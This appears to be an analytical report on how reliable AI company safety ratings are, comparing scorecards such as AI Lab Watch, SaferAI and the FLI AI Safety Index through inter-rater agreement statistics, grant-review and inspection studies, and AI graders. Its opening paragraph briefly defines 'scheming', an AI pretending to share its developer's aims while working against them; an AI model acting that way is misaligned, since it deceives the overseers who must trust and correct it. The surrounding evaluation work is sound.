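AI Lab Watch looks like a fixed rubric, with criteria, weights and percentages, but one person chose nearly all of them. Stein-Perlman groups the criteria into categories such as testing for dangerous capabilities, preventing misuse, securing models against theft and preparing for "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its developer's aims while working against them. Each category has a weight, as does each criterion within it.

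These weights reflect both how important a topic currently is for safety and how much the available evidence reveals about it. A publisher has good reason to consider both, since graders can't use even a vital topic to distinguish between companies that disclose nothing about it. But combining the two in one number makes the total score harder to interpret, because a low weight could mean either that the topic is unimportant or that outsiders can learn little about it.

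The category scores vary more than the overall percentages suggest. In a July 2025 copy of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. For sharing information about risks, Anthropic had 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%. Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek had 0%. A reader who cared mainly about planning would rank the companies differently from one who cared mainly about information sharing.

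Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the reader Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its author doubted them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information, and that he saw no obvious way to make them less prominent without losing their value. Another reader, Anders Lindström, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. SaferAI's scale defines what a score means for single criteria, but not for totals.

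Stein-Perlman no longer maintains the site but has left open the possibility of returning to it or handing it over to someone else. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's record of companies' safety research for the Existential Safety sheets, adding research published since the last update.

### Where judgment enters a rubric

SaferAI took its criteria from established risk management, but its researchers helped write the document that adapted them to AI, so it is partly testing companies against its own proposal. A different team might have given more space to safety research or to the harms AI is already causing.

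The list of criteria has also changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a July 2025 table based on SaferAI's criteria, scores the method and the expertise of a company's internal search for unknown risks separately. SaferAI's later study has one criterion for both. Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33%, the highest of the five companies in the earlier table, to 23% in the later study, behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Its score for covering known risks rose slightly and its score for unknown risks stayed at zero, so the fall must have come from risk modelling. The scores do not show whether Meta's text had changed or SaferAI had become stricter.

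SaferAI's researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was for managing risk. The heaviest criteria are each worth 5% of the total, including whether a company justifies excluding certain risks from its framework. The lightest, at 0.19%, is whether a company promises not to interfere with the findings of evaluations. All twelve companies scored zero on this criterion, but making the promise in full would raise a company's total by less than a fifth of a point. Readers who worry about companies suppressing bad results may object to this low weight. It is low partly because the criterion sits one level deeper in the rubric than the one on excluded risks, so its share is divided one more time.

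The weights of the four main parts can also change the ranking. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point when all four count equally, but OpenAI would lead by a fraction of a point if risk identification counted twice.

A scale with partial credit has more boundaries than a yes-or-no indicator, so scorers will face more borderline cases, but each one usually matters less. On SaferAI's heaviest criteria, raising a score from 50% to 75% changes the total by 1.25 points, compared with 3.3 points for one indicator in the White House study. A 1.25-point change is still enough to close the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

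For example, OpenAI received 50% on the criterion about leaving out risks, while Meta received 10%. Yet Stelling and colleagues credit both companies with publishing tests for which risks to include, such as whether a harm is plausible and whether it would be irreversible, and criticise both for not explaining why the excluded risks fail those tests. The full reasons for the scores may explain the difference, which is worth 2 points of Meta's total, but the checklist alone does not.

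## Whether graders agree with one another

A second, independent scorer might have given Meta 25% or 50% on that criterion instead of 10%. Only two of the five main schemes, the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the White House commitments study, have published figures on how often their scorers differ. The best evidence on agreement within expert panels comes from other fields, mainly the review of research grants.

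### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance. If two graders each pass 90% of companies at random, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For yes-or-no indicators, if one grader says yes in a share *a* of cases and the other in a share *b*, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa suits two graders who put every case into one of a few categories. Its basic form doesn't suit letter grades, because it treats a disagreement between B and B- as equal to one between A and F.

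The intraclass correlation is better for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things graded. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a study of grant applications, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) explain that a value of 0.75 means 75% of the variation comes from the applications and the rest from other things, such as the reviewers' scoring styles. Researchers commonly treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability.

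Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement observed (D_o) with the disagreement expected by chance (D_e):

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, human or AI, with several kinds of scale, and with missing grades. It would therefore suit the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers each grade only some of the domains. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, treat an alpha of 0.8 as reliable and 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions.

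None of these statistics measures accuracy. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, give the example of a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, so everyone who uses it gets the same wrong answer. A scoring rule can have a similar effect. To treat companies consistently, Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two scorers who follow this rule will agree about Meta more easily than two who must weigh the partnerships against the encryption, but their score will not account for the encryption.

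### What the rating schemes report

In the Transparency Index and the White House study, two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and then discussed their differences. The table shows how often their first scores matched. The 2023 kappa is published, and the other figures are estimates.

| Study | Scores compared | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
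| Transparency Index 2023 | 1,000 | 85.2% | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Transparency Index 2024 | 1,400 | 85.3% | 0.51 | about 0.70 |
| Transparency Index 2025 | 1,300 | 89.4% | 0.57 | about 0.75 |
| White House commitments study | 480 | 75.6% | 0.50 | about 0.51 |

Wang and colleagues describe their agreement, on 363 of 480 scores, as substantial. The companies met 53.3% of the indicators on average. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, chance agreement would be 0.533² + 0.467², or about 0.50, and kappa would be

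(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

This is "moderate" agreement on the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which the Transparency Index researchers used in 2023. "Substantial" agreement starts at 0.61.

The calculation uses the final scores because the researchers did not report the average of the initial scores. Using the initial scores would change kappa little. It would be 0.46 if both scorers had initially awarded 35% of the points, or both 65%, and 0.52 if one had awarded 45% and the other 60%. The same method gives 0.68 for the 2023 Transparency Index, close to the published 0.67.

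For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues report the highest agreement so far, with 138 disagreements in 1,300 scores. They give no kappa, but they report that companies' responses later raised the average score by 9.7 points to 40.7, so the scorers must at first have awarded about 31% of the points. At that rate, chance agreement is 0.57 and kappa is about 0.75.

These disagreements can matter for a company's total. The White House scorers differed on 117 scores, or about seven per company, and each score was worth 3.3 percentage points. If each disagreement was equally likely to go either way, the two scorers' totals for a company would typically have differed by about 9 points, which is more than the 3.3 points by which OpenAI finished ahead of Anthropic. The same calculation gives about 3 points for the 2025 Transparency Index. Scorers presumably corrected some errors through discussion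 before publication, particularly where one of them had missed a document.

The other three schemes offer no comparable figures. AI Lab Watch has a single scorer, so agreement cannot be measured. Stelling and colleagues report no agreement rate for SaferAI's method and could not have calculated one, because only one researcher scored each criterion from scratch. The Future of Life Institute has the necessary data, but the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate any of the four statistics.

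### What averaging does for a panel

A panel can produce a fairly reliable average from unreliable individual grades. If a single grader's reliability is *r*, measured as an intraclass correlation, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* graders:

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single grader has a reliability of 0.4, the average of four graders has a reliability of 0.73 and the average of seven has 0.82. The four-grader case may be closer to how the AI Safety Index grades any one domain.

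When graders share errors, the formula overestimates the reliability of a panel's average. Suppose that 40% of the variation in single grades comes from real differences between companies, 20% from errors that all the graders share, and 40% from each grader's own errors. The shared errors are counted as agreement, so the measured reliability of a single grader is 0.6, and the formula predicts 0.91 for the average of seven graders. But only 61% of the variation in that average comes from real differences between companies.

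Graders could report high agreement and still be wrong if a panel relied on misleading evidence sheets or two rubric scorers misread a criterion in the same way.

### How well expert reviewers of grants agree

Experts who review grants, like those who grade AI companies, read long documents, weigh many strengths and weaknesses, and give a score on a short scale. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The intraclass correlation for a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Applications typically had three to five reviewers, and averaging their scores raised the correlation to between 0.50 and 0.65. If the AI Safety Index's reviewers were no more reliable than this, averaging even seven reviewers' grades in a domain would raise it to only 0.61 to 0.74, and the top of that range is just short of the usual threshold for good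 reliability.

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) describes a smaller experiment that replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. The study examined the scores and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to a set of 25 applications. It found no agreement on the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

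The reviewers disagreed partly because they turned criticisms into scores differently. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer scored consistently, but that reviewers differed in how much a given number of weaknesses lowered the score. The AI Safety Index's grading scales allow the same problem, because two reviewers could agree on everything wrong with a company's testing and still give it a B and a D.

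The most serious objection to applying this result elsewhere is that the NIH had funded all of the applications, some immediately and others after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. When everything under review is good, even small grading errors can be larger than the differences in quality. The AI Safety Index covers a much wider range of quality. Suppose that a reviewer's grade is typically off by 0.7 grade points, the distance from a C+ to a B, and that companies differ in a domain about as much as they do in their overall scores for Summer 2026. A single reviewer's reliability would then be about 0.59 across all nine companies but only 0.18 across the top three, so reviewers would be quite good at telling Anthropic from Mistral but poor at telling it from OpenAI.

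In a later experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which had been funded. Agreement was still low on every dimension of the NIH's official rubric, so a narrow range of quality does not fully explain the disagreement.

Some grant programmes report high agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union research programme, found that the experts, usually three per proposal, agreed closely even before they met to discuss their scores. The high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason, according to the study. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will have similar scores, but they may still be unable to pick out the best proposals.

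Choosing more specialised reviewers doesn't seem to increase agreement. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones, and their level of expertise made little difference. Some of this gap may arise because two people are less likely to agree on a verdict that both rarely give. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more, but found about 15% more disagreement among reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject. Specialists may notice different things, so some of their disagreement may be useful information that is lost in an average.

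Discussion raises agreement among graders, but perhaps only within their own group. In slides on their NIH research, Carnes and Pier report an alpha, a measure of agreement, of 0.08 between individual reviewers. After discussion, alpha was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels that had read the same applications. The workshop in a Delphi study of safety frameworks could have the same effect. The study's organisers would learn more by comparing two separate groups than by measuring how far one group had converged.

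### Which gaps in the AI Safety Index are larger than the noise

Even without FLI's individual grades, one can estimate how large a gap between two companies would have to be to make chance an unlikely explanation, given an assumption about how much reviewers differ. A reviewer who is strict with everyone does not affect the gaps, because all nine companies lose about the same amount. Only errors specific to a company matter, as when one reviewer is harsher on Meta than the others are.

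Let *s* be the typical size of such an error in a single grade. Assume that four reviewers grade each domain and that errors in the six domains are independent. The typical error in the gap between two companies' overall scores is then

s × √[2 / (4 × 6)] ≈ 0.29s

The usual rule of thumb is to rely on a gap only if it is at least about twice this size. The table applies this rule to neighbouring companies in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 ranking, for three values of *s*. The middle assumption, an error of 0.7 grade points, equals two steps on the letter scale.

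| Neighbouring companies | Gap | s = 0.5 (needs 0.29) | s = 0.7 (needs 0.40) | s = 1.0 (needs 0.58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | Larger | Within noise | Within noise |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | Within noise | Within noise | Within noise |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 0.69 | Larger | Larger | Larger |
| Meta and Z.ai | 0.44 | Larger | Larger | Within noise |
| Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | 0.01 | Within noise | Within noise | Within noise |
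| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 0.22 | Within noise | Within noise | Within noise |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 0.18 | Within noise | Within noise | Within noise |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | 0.14 | Within noise | Within noise | Within noise |

On the middle assumption, the Index supports three groups: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top, Meta on its own, and the other five below. Anthropic's lead of 0.65 over Google DeepMind also looks real.

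Errors are probably smaller at the bottom of the table, where most grades are Fs and reviewers cannot go lower, so the order of the last five companies may be a little more informative than the table suggests. But errors may be correlated across domains, since a reviewer who is too harsh on a company's governance may also be too harsh on its testing. If the panel's errors about a company had a correlation of 0.5 between domains, two companies' scores would need to differ by about 0.76 to be distinguishable, and no two neighbours in the table differ by that much. The top three would still be clearly ahead of the bottom five.

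Letter grades are less stable than the ranking, because a tiny change can push a score across a boundary. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, OpenAI scored 2.31 and received a C+. In Summer 2026 it scored 2.28, just below the 2.30 boundary, and the results table lists it as a C with a downward arrow. With four reviewers in each domain, if one reviewer gave OpenAI a C+ instead of a B in one domain and nothing else changed, its score would drop by 0.03. A single step, from a B to a B-, might have been enough to cross the boundary.

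The other two leaders are also close to a boundary. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B-, and Google DeepMind's 2.01 is 0.01 above a C-. On the middle assumption, the typical error in one company's overall score is about 0.14, several times larger than any of these margins. If a new panel of similar reviewers graded the same evidence, OpenAI would have roughly a 44% chance of getting a C+ or better.

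Changes in rank need similar caution. The Future of Life Institute's key findings include Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. In Winter 2025, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth, and the bottom five companies were within 0.19 points of each other. Meta's score then rose by 0.22, which could easily be noise. xAI's score fell by 0.52, which is harder to dismiss, although a change in the panel's membership could account for some of the drop.

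### Whether more detailed criteria raise agreement

Graders should differ less if the criteria tell them exactly what to look for, and the AI rating schemes provide some support for this. Wang and colleagues took their indicators word for word from the White House commitments, which are often vague. One indicator is whether a company takes steps to protect children. They name this ambiguity as a main source of their initial disagreements, along with the uneven detail of companies' documents. Each Transparency Index indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure, and its scorers agreed considerably more often than Wang and colleagues did.

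Agreement also rose when Wan and colleagues tightened the Transparency Index for 2025. Under an older indicator, companies earned a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even an incomplete one. The replacement requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically trained for in the later stages of development. An evaluation also now counts as reproducible only if its code and prompts are released. Percent agreement rose from 85.3% to 89.4%, but only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the list of companies changed too, so the tighter wording may not explain the whole increase.

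Few researchers have tested the idea directly. A review published by the UK government found little systematic evidence comparing goals-based and rules-based regulation. Braithwaite and Braithwaite provide some of the few figures, which are evidence against the idea.

In 1987, the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, such as whether a home had a "homelike environment" and whether staff respected residents' dignity. Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected inspectors to apply them inconsistently. To test this, they had a senior nurse inspect each of 50 homes at the same time as the official team of two or three people, without discussing the standards with the team. The nurse and the team each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The reliability of the total scores was 0.93 before the two sides compared notes and 0.96 afterwards.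 Even on the homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the homes passed, so the agreement was not a result of nearly every home passing.

American inspectors had far more detailed instructions. In most states they were checking more than a thousand federal and state rules. Three studies compared two teams' findings in the same homes:

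- In Wisconsin, state and federal inspectors visited 20 homes about a month apart. Of the 437 violations they cited in total, only 8% appeared on both lists.
- In Tennessee, a second team visited 21 homes a day after the first. It cited only 25% of the rules that the first team had cited, although it found twice as many violations overall.
- In New York and Massachusetts, two teams inspected 13 homes at the same time, and 58% of the violations appeared on both lists.

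Braithwaite and Braithwaite observed inspections in both countries and concluded that the number of rules was one cause of the inconsistency. Nobody could check a thousand rules in one visit. Inspectors forgot some and relied on a familiar few, often those closest to their own profession. They tended to decide first that something was wrong and then look for a rule to cite, so the number of violations they cited depended on how hard they searched. Australian teams could go through all 31 standards together, list the good and bad evidence for each, and explain every rating to the home's managers.

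The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two sets of figures measure different things. The Australian figure of 0.93 is for total scores, in which errors on individual standards partly cancel out. The American percentages measure the overlap between lists of violations and leave out the rules that both teams found a home had followed. If two teams each cite 20 rules out of 500 and have five in common, their lists overlap by only 14%, yet they agree on 94% of the rules, and kappa is about 0.22.

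These studies have other weaknesses. The Wisconsin visits were a month apart, so conditions could have changed, though according to an internal government memorandum, most of the violations in the second inspection already existed during the first. The Australian study compared inspectors only within the same state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected serious inconsistency between states. People in the Australian industry also shared an understanding of the standards to an unusual degree, since 93% of the homes' directors of nursing had attended a course on them.

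However, national differences and the choice of statistic probably don't explain everything. In a separate result from Wisconsin, teams of two professionals rated nine homes on just 11 criteria and their reliability averaged 0.78, so American inspectors could evidently agree when they had a short list.

For AI companies, the danger of too many criteria probably depends on how much time graders have for each one. SaferAI has 65 criteria, far fewer than a thousand, and its researchers wrote a reason for every score, so they could not skip a criterion as a hurried inspector might. The AI Safety Index has broader headings, like the Australian system's, but its reviewers receive 333 entries, covering 37 indicators for each of nine companies, and do not have to record a judgment on each entry. One reviewer may concentrate on whistleblowing and another on company structure, much as an American pharmacist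 and nurse looked for different violations.

Clear wording may also matter more for grading AI developers than it did for inspecting nursing homes. In the Australian study, about half of the disagreements arose because the inspectors had picked up different information, and the other half because they interpreted the standards differently. Graders who read the same framework or evidence sheet are less likely to disagree for the first reason, so a larger share of their disagreements should come from interpretation, which more precise criteria can reduce.

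## Whether someone else would get the same result

Two scorers on one team may agree closely, while a stranger who starts from the published method arrives at a different score. "The same result" can mean three things:

- Repeatability: the same team scores the same evidence again and gives the same scores.
- Reproducibility: a new team follows the published method and gives the same scores.
- Convergence: a different method aimed at the same thing puts the companies in much the same order.

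### What each scheme could pass

None of the five main schemes reports a test of repeatability or reproducibility. The Transparency Index and the White House study come closest because they used double scoring, but in each case both scorers belonged to the team that wrote the criteria. The table shows what a proper test would involve.

| Scheme | Same team again | New team, same method |
|---|---|---|
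| FLI AI Safety Index | Reviewers could regrade an old edition's sheets | A new panel could grade the same sheets, but would have no weights to follow |
| SaferAI ratings | Easy, since the evidence is twelve dated documents | Feasible, since the checklists, scale and weights are public |
| AI Lab Watch | Only Stein-Perlman could do it | Hard, since the scores are largely one person's judgment calls |
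| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Feasible from saved reports | Feasible for the scoring, hard for the gathering of evidence |
| White House commitments study | Feasible from saved documents | Feasible if the companies' web pages still exist |

FLI's reviewers set their own weights, so a second panel that cared more about whistleblowing and less about company structure would reach different grades while still following the method. If a second team using SaferAI's rubric gets a different score, however, either someone has made a mistake or a criterion is ambiguous, and the publisher can find out which.

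Stelling and colleagues say that publishing their method and the reasons for their scores lets outsiders verify and replicate the ratings. A reader who finds SaferAI's reason for a score sensible has verified the score but not replicated it, because they might well have given a different score without seeing the reason first. Replication would require new scorers who work from the frameworks and checklists alone.

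For a rough estimate, suppose a new team's score on each criterion typically differs from SaferAI's by 15 percentage points, in either direction and independently of the other criteria. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a company's total would typically change by 15/√65, or about 1.9 points, and the gap between two companies by about 2.6. The real weights are unequal, which makes both figures somewhat larger. On these assumptions, the new team would have about a one-in-three chance of reversing the order of two companies that SaferAI puts one point apart, but almost no chance of putting Meta above Anthropic, which SaferAI puts 13 points ahead.

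The Transparency Index would be harder to reproduce because its researchers spend months talking with the companies. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers about improving them scored considerably higher. A new team with less influence over the companies could apply the same 100 indicators and report lower scores.

### The clash over Meta and Google DeepMind

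The schemes differ most clearly on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scores Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. The AI Safety Index also ranks Google DeepMind higher.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer scheme, the Systemic Risk Index, which follows the majority approach. It grades AI models' responses to 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and does not assess company policies.

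| Scheme | What it grades | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Published safety frameworks | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Company conduct | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Company conduct and policies | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Systemic Risk Index | Models' responses to tests | 50.9 (C) | 33.9 (D+) |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what they chose to grade. They credit only the commitments in a framework, while the other company ratings also count things such as safety research and model cards. Meta's framework is more explicit about risk modelling and gives more detail on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. Stelling and colleagues consider the ratings complementary rather than conflicting.

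Their figures support the point about risk modelling. Meta scored 41% on it and Google DeepMind at most 29%. The topic is worth 10% of the total, so it gives Meta an advantage of at least 1.2 points, which is more than its overall lead. The point about monitoring is weaker, because monitoring belongs to risk treatment, where Google DeepMind leads by 27% to 20%. Whatever Meta gains on monitoring, it loses on the rest of risk treatment.

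xAI's position also depends on the scheme, as Meta's and Google DeepMind's do. The Systemic Risk Index and the AI Safety Index cover the same nine companies and agree on the top two and the bottom two, with a rank correlation of 0.75. But xAI is third in the Systemic Risk Index and seventh in the AI Safety Index. The FLI panel marked xAI down partly for the reported misuse of its Grok chatbot, and a test of model responses would not detect an incident of that kind.

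### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors face a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance record, usually called ESG ratings. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings of six agencies and found that the correlation between two agencies' scores averaged only 0.54. They sorted all the agencies' indicators into one common list of categories. This let them see which categories an agency rated, what score it gave in each and how much each one counted towards its total. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

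- Scope: one agency rates something that another leaves out. This accounted for 38% of the disagreement.
- Measurement: both agencies rate the same thing but score it differently. This accounted for 56%.
- Weights: the agencies attach different importance to the same thing. This accounted for 6%.

They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave in particular categories. This closely resembles a halo effect, and it means some of the measurement disagreement came from the raters rather than the facts.

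A full version of this analysis isn't possible for AI developers because only five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the AI Safety Index, and the Index has no fixed weights within its domains. But the same three questions still apply to the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind.

Different weights could explain why SaferAI and AI Lab Watch rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders, but not why AI Lab Watch gives Meta only one-quarter of Google DeepMind's score. If SaferAI raised risk treatment from 25% to 35% of its total and divided the rest equally among the other three parts, Google DeepMind would move ahead of Meta. But under any weights for the four parts, Meta's total would be at least about three-quarters of Google DeepMind's, because that is its share in risk treatment, where it does worst relative to Google DeepMind.

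Scope probably explains most of the gap, because the panel's preference for Google DeepMind mostly disappears when it assesses roughly what SaferAI assesses. The closest match in scope is the AI Safety Index's Safety Frameworks domain, which uses SaferAI's headings and evidence. Reviewers there gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, the closest the two companies' grades come in any of the six domains. In the other five, their grades differ by 0.4 to 1.4 grade points.

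The remaining difference may come from measurement. The panel still puts Google DeepMind ahead on frameworks, and SaferAI doesn't. However, the panel read frameworks from April 2026 and SaferAI read earlier ones, so new wording could explain the difference as easily as different judgment could. Otherwise, SaferAI's totals and the panel's framework grades put the five companies that both cover in the same order. This is good agreement, though less impressive than it would be if the two schemes didn't share evidence.

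In the ESG study, more than half of the agencies' disagreement was about how to score things they all claimed to measure. That is a reason not to attribute other disagreements to differences in scope too quickly. Scope is the most comfortable explanation for a publisher because it implies that nobody scored anything wrongly.

### Comparing one edition with the next

Readers also want to know whether a company is improving, which requires scores from different years to be comparable. They can stop being comparable when the panel's members change. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain and one is a full grade point stricter than the rest. If a typical reviewer replaces the strict one, every company's average rises by 0.25 although no company has changed. The ranking stays the same, but the companies all falsely appear to have improved. Meta's rise between the last two editions of the AI Safety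 Index was 0.22, which is smaller than the rise in this example.

The panel changed between those editions, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores each moved by 0.03 or less. It therefore seems unlikely that the new panel was stricter or more lenient overall, unless that difference happened to cancel real changes at both companies. The Future of Life Institute could test this by asking each new panel to regrade a few of the previous edition's sheets.

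A rubric's scores become harder to compare over time when its publisher changes the criteria, the evidence or the list of companies. The Transparency Index has changed all three. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, and neither change has a single cause.

The 2024 edition kept the original 100 indicators but replaced the researchers' search for public information with reports from the companies. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise in scores to information that companies published for the first time in those reports. The companies did become more open, but they did so because the new procedure prompted them to.

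In 2025, the researchers rewrote most of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Without those three companies, the average would have been about 45.5, so adding them explains roughly 5 points of the 17-point drop. The rest comes from some mixture of stricter indicators and less disclosure. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. These losses should have been similar if the indicators had been the only cause.

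The source of the evidence doesn't explain these differences either. Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024 and left the researchers to gather the information in 2025, yet Anthropic's score barely fell while Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds. Some of the decline must be real. AI21 Labs, for instance, published figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. That example is more trustworthy than the average because it doesn't depend on how anyone worded an indicator.

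SaferAI also changed which evidence it counts. Its first ratings, in 2024, counted everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. The later study counts only the framework, partly because companies publish very different amounts and the old approach could favour the larger ones. For example, Anthropic described open-ended testing for unknown risks in a 2022 paper. SaferAI could count that testing under the old rule, but can now count it only if the framework also mentions it. Stelling and colleagues say they will keep their method fixed so that readers can track each company, but scores are comparable only from the later study onwards.

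A publisher can correct for changed criteria more easily than for a changed panel, provided it keeps the old documents. It can score last year's evidence against this year's criteria and print both results. Correcting for a changed panel would require more time from experts, and some members of the old panel may no longer be available.

### AI models as graders

An AI model can apply a long checklist to many documents, and a publisher can rerun the grading at little cost, which might make scores more repeatable. Several 2026 studies are relevant, but none had AI models grade a developer's policies or conduct.

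Naik, Poudel and colleagues came closest to testing a fixed rubric in *AgentStripes* (2026). They graded 30 publicly available AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. Three AI judges read selected files from each program and rated 40 features from 0 to 3, such as whether a run has a limit and whether the program needs approval for risky actions. The judges could abstain if they had not seen enough. Fixed rules then converted the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 "stripes", but no program could earn more than two without evidence from actual runs.

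When three fresh judges read the same files, 27 of the 30 levels came out the same, a kappa of 0.79. In another comparison, of 22 programs, a newer version of the software had reselected most of the files, and only 11 levels matched. The kappa was 0.09, close to chance.

The two panels still mostly agreed on the features they both rated, so the judges had not become erratic. But the result depended on which files the software picked for them. The judges typically saw 11 files from a program with more than 130, and they abstained from rating the limit on runs if the file that set it was missing. The rules could not award a level without that rating.

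Company ratings probably have the same weakness. SaferAI largely avoids it by reading one document per company. The AI Safety Index is more vulnerable to it because staff choose which facts go into the evidence sheets. When Wan and colleagues tried AI agents for this part of the work, the agents helped find what companies had disclosed, but the researchers still had to review every item.

The same ratings can also produce different levels under different rules. Naik and colleagues changed how they treated missing evidence after they had seen the first results. Under the old rule, no program had zero stripes, 26 had one and four had two. Under the new rule, nine programs had zero stripes, 20 had one stripe and one had two, although no judge had changed a rating. A publisher that automates its scoring still has to choose the rules, and even a perfectly repeatable grader's results would depend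 on that choice.

An AI grader may also change, because its provider can update or retire the model while keeping the same name. Even within this study, 87 of the 90 main sets of answers in the judges' logs came from one version of Claude Sonnet and three came from another. A publisher trying to repeat its 2026 scores in 2028 might find that the grader no longer exists.

### Repeatable scores and correct ones

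All of the AgentStripes judges came from one model family, and no human rated the same programs, so the high agreement shows that the judges were consistent but not that they were accurate. The software confirmed that 99% of the passages the judges quoted were in the files, but nobody has yet checked whether those passages justified the ratings.

Studies that compare AI graders with people give mixed results. For the Systemic Risk Index, Emmerson and colleagues had two models from different companies score responses against each benchmark's own criteria. Two people also scored a sample without seeing the models' scores. The models agreed with the people about as well as the two people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.82. Agreement was higher than among the human scorers in the White House study, though the questions were narrower.

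Even narrow questions don't guarantee agreement. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), AI judges decided whether an answer contained a refusal, a warning or advice to be careful. The researchers had predicted that every pair of judges would agree at least 85% of the time, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed 77% of the time. That is about the same as the White House study's two human scorers on their yes-or-no indicators. A publisher that switched from one of these models to the other could change many of its scores while using the same rubric.

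*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, tested AI models on policy documents, which are closer to the material that company graders read. Five models scored how similar each pair of documents was on 15 topics, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Three AI safety researchers scored two of the pairs, and the models' scores differed from theirs by between 1 and 2 points on average.

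The experts also differed from one another, so that result is less poor than it sounds. Their published scores were 0.8 points apart on average, and on one topic they gave 0, 2 and 3. The models were mostly small or mid-sized open ones and had no detailed scoring guide or worked examples, so a leading model with SaferAI's checklists might do better. The choice of model affected the gap more than the choice of expert did. The scores also measured similarity, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can tell a good safety policy from a bad one.

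The evidence on judging quality is less encouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance, and small differences between the other models mean little.

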